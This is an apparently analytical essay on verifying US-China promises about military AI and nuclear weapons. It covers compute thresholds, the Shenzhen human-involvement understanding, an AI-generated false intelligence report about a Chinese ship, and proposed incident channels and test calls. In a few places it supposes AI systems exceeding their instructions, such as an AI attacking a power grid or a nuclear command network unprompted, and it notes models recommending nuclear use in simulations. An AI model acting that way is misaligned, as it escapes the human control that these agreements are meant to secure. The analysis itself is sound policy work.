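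The leading state could instead offer assurances. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might reassure others if AI brought it close to a decisive advantage, and recommends continued diplomacy and changes to AI systems and institutions. It also concedes that a state's assurances may be a poor guide to how it behaves once it has overwhelming power. Rivals would have to act on those assurances before then, while they could still respond.

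A smaller exchange would be easier to accept. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two countries begin by telling each other where their main AI data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. Satellites can already find many of the buildings, so disclosing their locations would give away little. Disclosing what the systems can do would be more useful but much harder to check, and a leading country that expected a lasting advantage would probably leave out its best system.

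### What would a rival learn about military AI?

Under Daley's agreement, each government would know months ahead that the other was training a large new model, but it would learn much less about the other's forces. A general model could help with planning, cyberattacks or supply orders, and the number of operations used to train it doesn't show which of these uses its owner intends.

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, are more hopeful about compute as a measure. They suggest that compute may be more closely related to specific risks in military systems than in AI generally. If so, governments could limit compute for military AI without restricting civilian research. They propose testing this hypothesis by studying how computing resources affect autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning.

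The hypothesis is most plausible for strategic planning, because a system that weighs intelligence reports, supplies and an enemy's likely response needs broad abilities, much like those of a large general model. It is least plausible for weapons that do one job. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, and their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Training a program to recognise tanks might take 200 chips for a month, or 144,000 chip-hours. That is about 0.2% of the threshold run in the earlier example, and power meters would probably not detect it.

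Missile defence has the same problem, because training software to tell warheads from decoys might take far less computing power than the threshold. A rival that saw no declaration could not rule out that the defences had improved.

Separating military from civilian training would be difficult too. The Claude model inside the Pentagon's Maven software was a commercial product, so a limit on military training runs would not have covered the run that produced it. Such a limit would also require monitors at military laboratories, where governments have the most to hide.

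Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below the threshold. The two governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more laboratories, with more secrets to protect and more false alarms.

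Developers can also improve a model after the main training run by training it a little further on military data, connecting it to other software, or letting it spend longer on each problem. Daley accepts that extra computing during inference, when the model is in use, can add new abilities without a new training run, and treats training compute as a warning sign that will have to change with the technology. Monitoring large-scale inference would help in some cases. A headquarters that ran thousands of copies of a planning system would need a data centre, which inspectors could monitor. But they would learn nothing this way about a drone, which carries its own small chip.

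Researchers could test Fujimoto and Benz's hypothesis by training models of several sizes for the same military task, such as picking out decoys or planning the defence of a base, and measuring how much performance improves with compute. The small models should also get whatever extra training and tools a real army would give them. If the small models then did nearly as well as the large ones, a compute limit would do little to restrain that use of AI, however well inspectors could verify compliance.

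## The United States and China, 2024 to 2026: promises without verification

Washington and Beijing have accepted none of the monitoring that Daley and others propose for large training runs. Their leaders made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons between November 2024 and November 2026, but attached no inspections or penalties. War on the Rocks (2026) therefore classifies the arrangements of September 2026 as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Two other promises would require restraint, because they would stop machines from deciding to use nuclear weapons or start major military operations.

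### What the two governments announced

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made this commitment in 2022, so it was new mainly for China.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, then held none for more than two years. Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

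Both governments also promised "strategic stability" in Beijing. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their accounts and concludes that they meant different things by it. They could easily understand "human control" differently too.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. The American list is The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two lists nearly match on AI. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel"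 for incidents. The American list uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, while the Chinese list uses the ordinary term.

The two sides' accounts differ mostly in what each added. China's list includes a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two militaries are to conclude "as soon as possible". China's account of the leaders' meeting also included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) reports that the American fact sheet mentions Trump's call for arms control talks with both Russia and China. The Chinese list omits this call.

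Neither list explains how the incident channel will work. Arab 48, an Arabic-language news site, points out that the White House named no procedure, responsible agency or types of incident. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of AI agents getting out of control and of cyberattacks by groups outside government. In a speech on 10 November, reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said that either side would be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

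### The understanding reached in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

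According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account, in which Xi calls on the two countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. As of 20 November, Washington had not published its own account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

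Bessent sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting and is a reasonable witness to what the leaders discussed. But he was also presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements, and the versions of it he described would have quite different effects.

| What happens | If humans must be involved in "any military decisions" | If a human must be involved in launching any "major military operation" |
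|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun in automatic mode shoots down a missile | Broken, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement | Kept |
| A general orders an air campaign, and AI picks the targets with nobody reviewing them | Broken | Kept |
| AI recommends a strike and an officer approves it in five seconds | Kept | Kept |
| An AI system attacks a power grid without orders | Broken | Depends on whether a cyberattack counts as a major operation |

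The two leaders can hardly have meant the strict version, since both navies use guns that fire automatically. The loose version allows almost everything either military is known to be doing, so neither government seems to have given anything up. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The third row of the table gives an example of this, which both versions allow.

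### The three-power nuclear dialogue

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later that day. Their short joint declaration, printed in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has one paragraph on nuclear weapons. The presidents repeat an older formula, that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise talks on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date for the talks and did not mention AI.

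Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) gives several reasons for modest expectations. The declaration included no steps to limit arsenals. Five nuclear powers, including these three, had endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Washington broke off talks with Moscow after the invasion. China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

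The two sides also showed signs of real bargaining. Bessent described a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. Xi's published remarks also omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. The omission may not mean much, because within days Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) carried the usual argument that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller.

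If the talks lead to limits, the three governments will have few inspection arrangements to build on, because New START expired in February 2026 and China never took part in it.

### What would count as a breach?

| Promise | What would break it | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | A system that can launch without a human decision | Almost nothing before a launch, except through spies or defectors |
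| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Not holding the November exchange | Whether it took place |
| AI incident channel (September 2026) | Unclear, because the published lists name no incident that requires a call | Whether a call gets an answer, but not whether the other side is keeping quiet about an incident |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication (September 2026) | Never signing it | Whether the two militaries have signed |
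| Humans involved in major military decisions (November 2026) | A major operation that a machine starts | The operation, but not who or what decided on it |
| Three-power nuclear dialogue (November 2026) | Never holding it | Whether it took place |

Both sides can easily check the promises to meet and to sign, which restrain neither of them, but they cannot check the two promises that would restrain their forces. They could also disagree about what counts as a promised meeting. According to the Korea Times, the November exchange on AI probably referred to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments could keep that promise without any technical talks.

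The 2024 promise is probably more reliable than it looks, because neither government has much to gain from breaking it. Few leaders would want to let a machine start a nuclear war. A government would be most tempted to do so if it expected a first strike to kill its leaders before they could order retaliation.

But the promise covers only the final decision. War on the Rocks notes that AI could distort the intelligence and early warning that leaders rely on, and that in research, some language models have tended to recommend nuclear use in simulated crises. A president with six minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system would still control the decision. The promise also allows both countries to put AI deeper into nuclear and related systems, and The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman, a researcher in Stockholm,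 who sees signs that they are doing so.

### The Chinese ship

The case that people cite most often for an incident channel comes from a single news report. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September, a few days before Xi's visit. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a fuller summary of what they found. During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, events went roughly like this:

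1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered details of a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. Armed Americans prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
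5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the mistake and called the operation off.

Four unnamed sources described the preparations, so there is fairly good evidence that the boarding nearly happened. One of them said the error "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. Later accounts rely on CNN's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

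A boarding would have been dangerous, but war was not the only likely result. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded, without any help from AI, that a Chinese ship called the *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks until it docked in Saudi Arabia, where inspectors searched it with American experts present and found nothing. The search settled the facts because both governments accepted it. China was furious and demanded an apology, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

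People made every important decision in the 2026 incident. An analyst circulated the report, officers planned the operation and officials cancelled it. If the boarding had gone ahead, it would have complied with the understanding that Bessent described two months after CNN's report. Involving people helps only if they have time and reason to doubt a machine's output. In this case, the standard format made the report look like ordinary intelligence. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

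An incident channel might have helped at some points but not at others. While the report was circulating, the Americans didn't know that AI had made a mistake, so they had no incident to report. They could have asked China about the cargo, but any government would deny carrying nuclear parts, and the question would have given the crew time to throw them overboard. Once officials had found the error and stopped, calling China would have meant revealing an embarrassing weakness to a rival that might never have noticed it.

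The channel would have been most useful if Americans had boarded the ship. A quick message that the intelligence was wrong, with an offer to leave and let others inspect the cargo, could have kept the two navies apart. Chinese officials would still have had to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had seized the ship deliberately and then changed its mind would also say that its AI had made a mistake.

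### Why the Cold War agreements worked

The 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement had little or no formal verification, and both worked fairly well. The hotline was easy to check because operators at each end exchanged test messages every hour.

Many of the important messages were also about things the other side could see. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. American carriers sent aircraft to help, and Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. The Soviet navy was watching the carriers and could see whether the aircraft did what Johnson had said. A claim that an AI system has malfunctioned is much harder to check, because the evidence is inside the sender's computers.

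The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with ships and aircraft that harassed one another, which had led to several collisions. It required ships to stay clear of each other's formations and banned crews from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. A captain could see without an inspector's help that a Soviet destroyer had aimed its guns at his ship. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, but each side could recognise a violation and produce photographs of it.

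A rule on how unmanned ships and aircraft behave near others could work the same way. Both crews would see a drone that came too close, whoever or whatever was flying it. The Shenzhen understanding is different because it concerns who made a decision, which the other side can't see.

Hotlines also work only if the other side answers, and Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Such delays would make the AI channel unreliable in a fast-moving crisis, when it would be needed most.

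It is also unclear who would answer the phone. Fudan University, citing Reuters, reports that the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate most of the AI talks. Those negotiators have the advantage of meeting often, and they may be well placed to handle a criminal group's misuse of a commercial model. But a naval officer about to board a ship would need to reach the other navy, and the memorandum on military crisis communication was still a plan in September.

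According to War on the Rocks, the hotline between Washington and Moscow led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, which the two governments gave a role in cyber incidents in 2013. Barack Obama used the line in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches through the centres during its invasion of Ukraine.

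### Red lines and a shared definition

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit, an American and a Chinese specialist proposed more exact promises. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University both belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times summarises their proposals:

- Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure.
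- Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare.
- Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents.

Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

The proposals on nuclear command systems address a real danger. If an AI system got into a nuclear command network, it might have malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions, and the country under attack could have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. But the red lines would be hard to check, because a government might detect the intrusion and even trace it without being able to tell whether a person had approved it.

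A complete ban on breaking into each other's nuclear command networks would be easier to check, because the victim would only have to detect the intrusion and trace it to the other country. But it would also require both countries to give up much more. Each probably wants to know as much as it can about the other's nuclear forces, and their intelligence agencies would object.

A promise can't be checked until both sides agree on what it means, so verification would need something like Jiang's shared definition, though the definition wouldn't verify anything by itself. Suppose it required a person to review each target for at least 30 seconds before a strike on the other country's territory. Inspectors could then check whether a record of approvals, like the engagement records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed, met that standard. Without a shared definition, each government could accuse the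 other of a violation that the other honestly denied.

### Should confidence-building come first?

War on the Rocks argues for confidence-building measures because the great powers have little appetite for new arms control agreements. AI makes such agreements harder, since it has many uses and neither government knows how large the military advantages will be. But both would lose from an accidental war, so they can share warnings without agreeing on limits. A state that suddenly stops following a routine also gives its rival some warning, as Russia did when it turned away inspectors in January 2022.

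This is a good argument for a channel that the two governments use and test. It is less persuasive for the Shenzhen understanding, because nobody could tell whether either side had stopped following it.

The case against such promises is that they can do harm by reassuring people. Shoker and colleagues point out that a state can lie about its plans more easily when a technology leaves little evidence of them. Suppose it would cost the United States 10 to protect its networks against an automated attack, and 100 to suffer the attack unprotected. The protection is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 10%. If the real chance is 15% with or without a Chinese promise, the United States should buy it. But if the promise persuaded American officials that the chance was only 5%, they would not buy it, and the country's expected loss would rise from 10 to 15.

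An unverifiable promise may also bind one side more than the other. American officials told reporters about the error over the Chinese ship, and a Chinese official would have been much less likely to reveal a similar error. If both governments broke the Shenzhen understanding, the public would probably hear about the American breach first.

So far there is little sign that the understanding has made either government less cautious. Washington tightened controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries. An empty promise does not harm armed forces that carry on as before. The greater risk is probably political, because leaders who can announce an agreement on human control will face less pressure to negotiate one that can be verified.

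### Checks that would cost little

The two governments could add some modest checks without letting inspectors near a weapon.

| Check | What it would show | What the United States would reveal | What China would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of doctrine | Which decisions each side reserves for people | Little beyond its published policy | Rules that it now keeps secret |
| Unannounced test calls | How quickly each side answers | Who is on duty | How much an officer may say without asking superiors |
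| Yearly list of AI incidents | What goes wrong, and how people catch it | Weaknesses in how it checks intelligence | Failures that its press wouldn't report |
| Exchange of test results | How models behave in simulated crises | How some of its best models fail | How far its models lag behind |
| Demonstration at a command post | That a person can stop an operation | Screens, procedures and speed | The same |
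| Joint exercise with a false alarm | How officers handle an AI error together | How it makes decisions under pressure | The same, and who has to approve a reply |

Test calls are probably the best place to start, because they address Freeman's doubt directly. Suppose each side makes one call a month at a random time. If the Chinese side had only a 70% chance of answering each call, it would have about a 1.4% chance of answering all twelve in a year, so a perfect record would be fairly strong evidence that somebody is there. It would be weaker evidence that anyone would answer in a crisis, when the person at the desk might have orders not to pick up.

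A list of incidents is harder to trust, since either side could leave out the worst ones. But the other side would sometimes already know about an incident. If a Chinese crew had noticed American aircraft circling their ship in the spring of 2026, Beijing could have checked whether the event was on the American list. If it was missing, Beijing would have had reason to suspect other omissions. An entry could simply say that a language model misidentified a cargo and a reviewer caught the error before anyone acted.

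Shoker and colleagues argue that disclosing a weakness in a system early would also give a rival more reason to accept that a later incident was a malfunction. A government could abuse this by disclosing a fault to prepare an excuse for a deliberate act. But the disclosure would show its rival how to exploit the system, which should discourage the government from trying this with a system it relied on.

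They also suggest that states exchange test results and the findings of red teams, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These show how a model behaves but not how it was built, so sharing them reveals less than a code inspection would. Rivals could start with a private joint session, much like a diplomatic war game, and later exchange the questions they used. However, tests cover only part of what a large model can do, and a government could bring a better-behaved model than the one its forces use. Such exchanges would be more useful for agreeing on which dangers are real than for proving that a military system is safe.

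Demonstrations have a similar limit, because a host can easily put a careful officer at the screen for one afternoon. Exchanging doctrine proves nothing in peacetime either, but it would give intelligence agencies something to compare with what they see in exercises. Shoker and colleagues suggest that early talks could try to define autonomy, and even disagreement would be informative. If China listed the approval of individual targets as a human decision and the United States didn't, both would learn that they had promised different things in Shenzhen.

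A joint exercise could use an invented version of the spring incident. Officers in both capitals would receive a false report about a fictional ship and have two hours to find the error and contact each other. Neither side would have to bring real software or intelligence. If the Chinese team needed permission from the top leadership before replying, both governments would discover this during the exercise and could agree in advance on what a duty officer may say.

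The checks would burden the two sides unequally. The United States already publishes much of its policy, so China would give up more secrecy by exchanging doctrine. Exchanging test results would be harder for the Americans, who think they are ahead. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters after the September summit that the United States led by at least a year, and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." Trading Chinese doctrine for American test results would be fairer, but Trump's remark suggests that test calls and exercises, which reveal almost nothing about the models, are more likely to come first.
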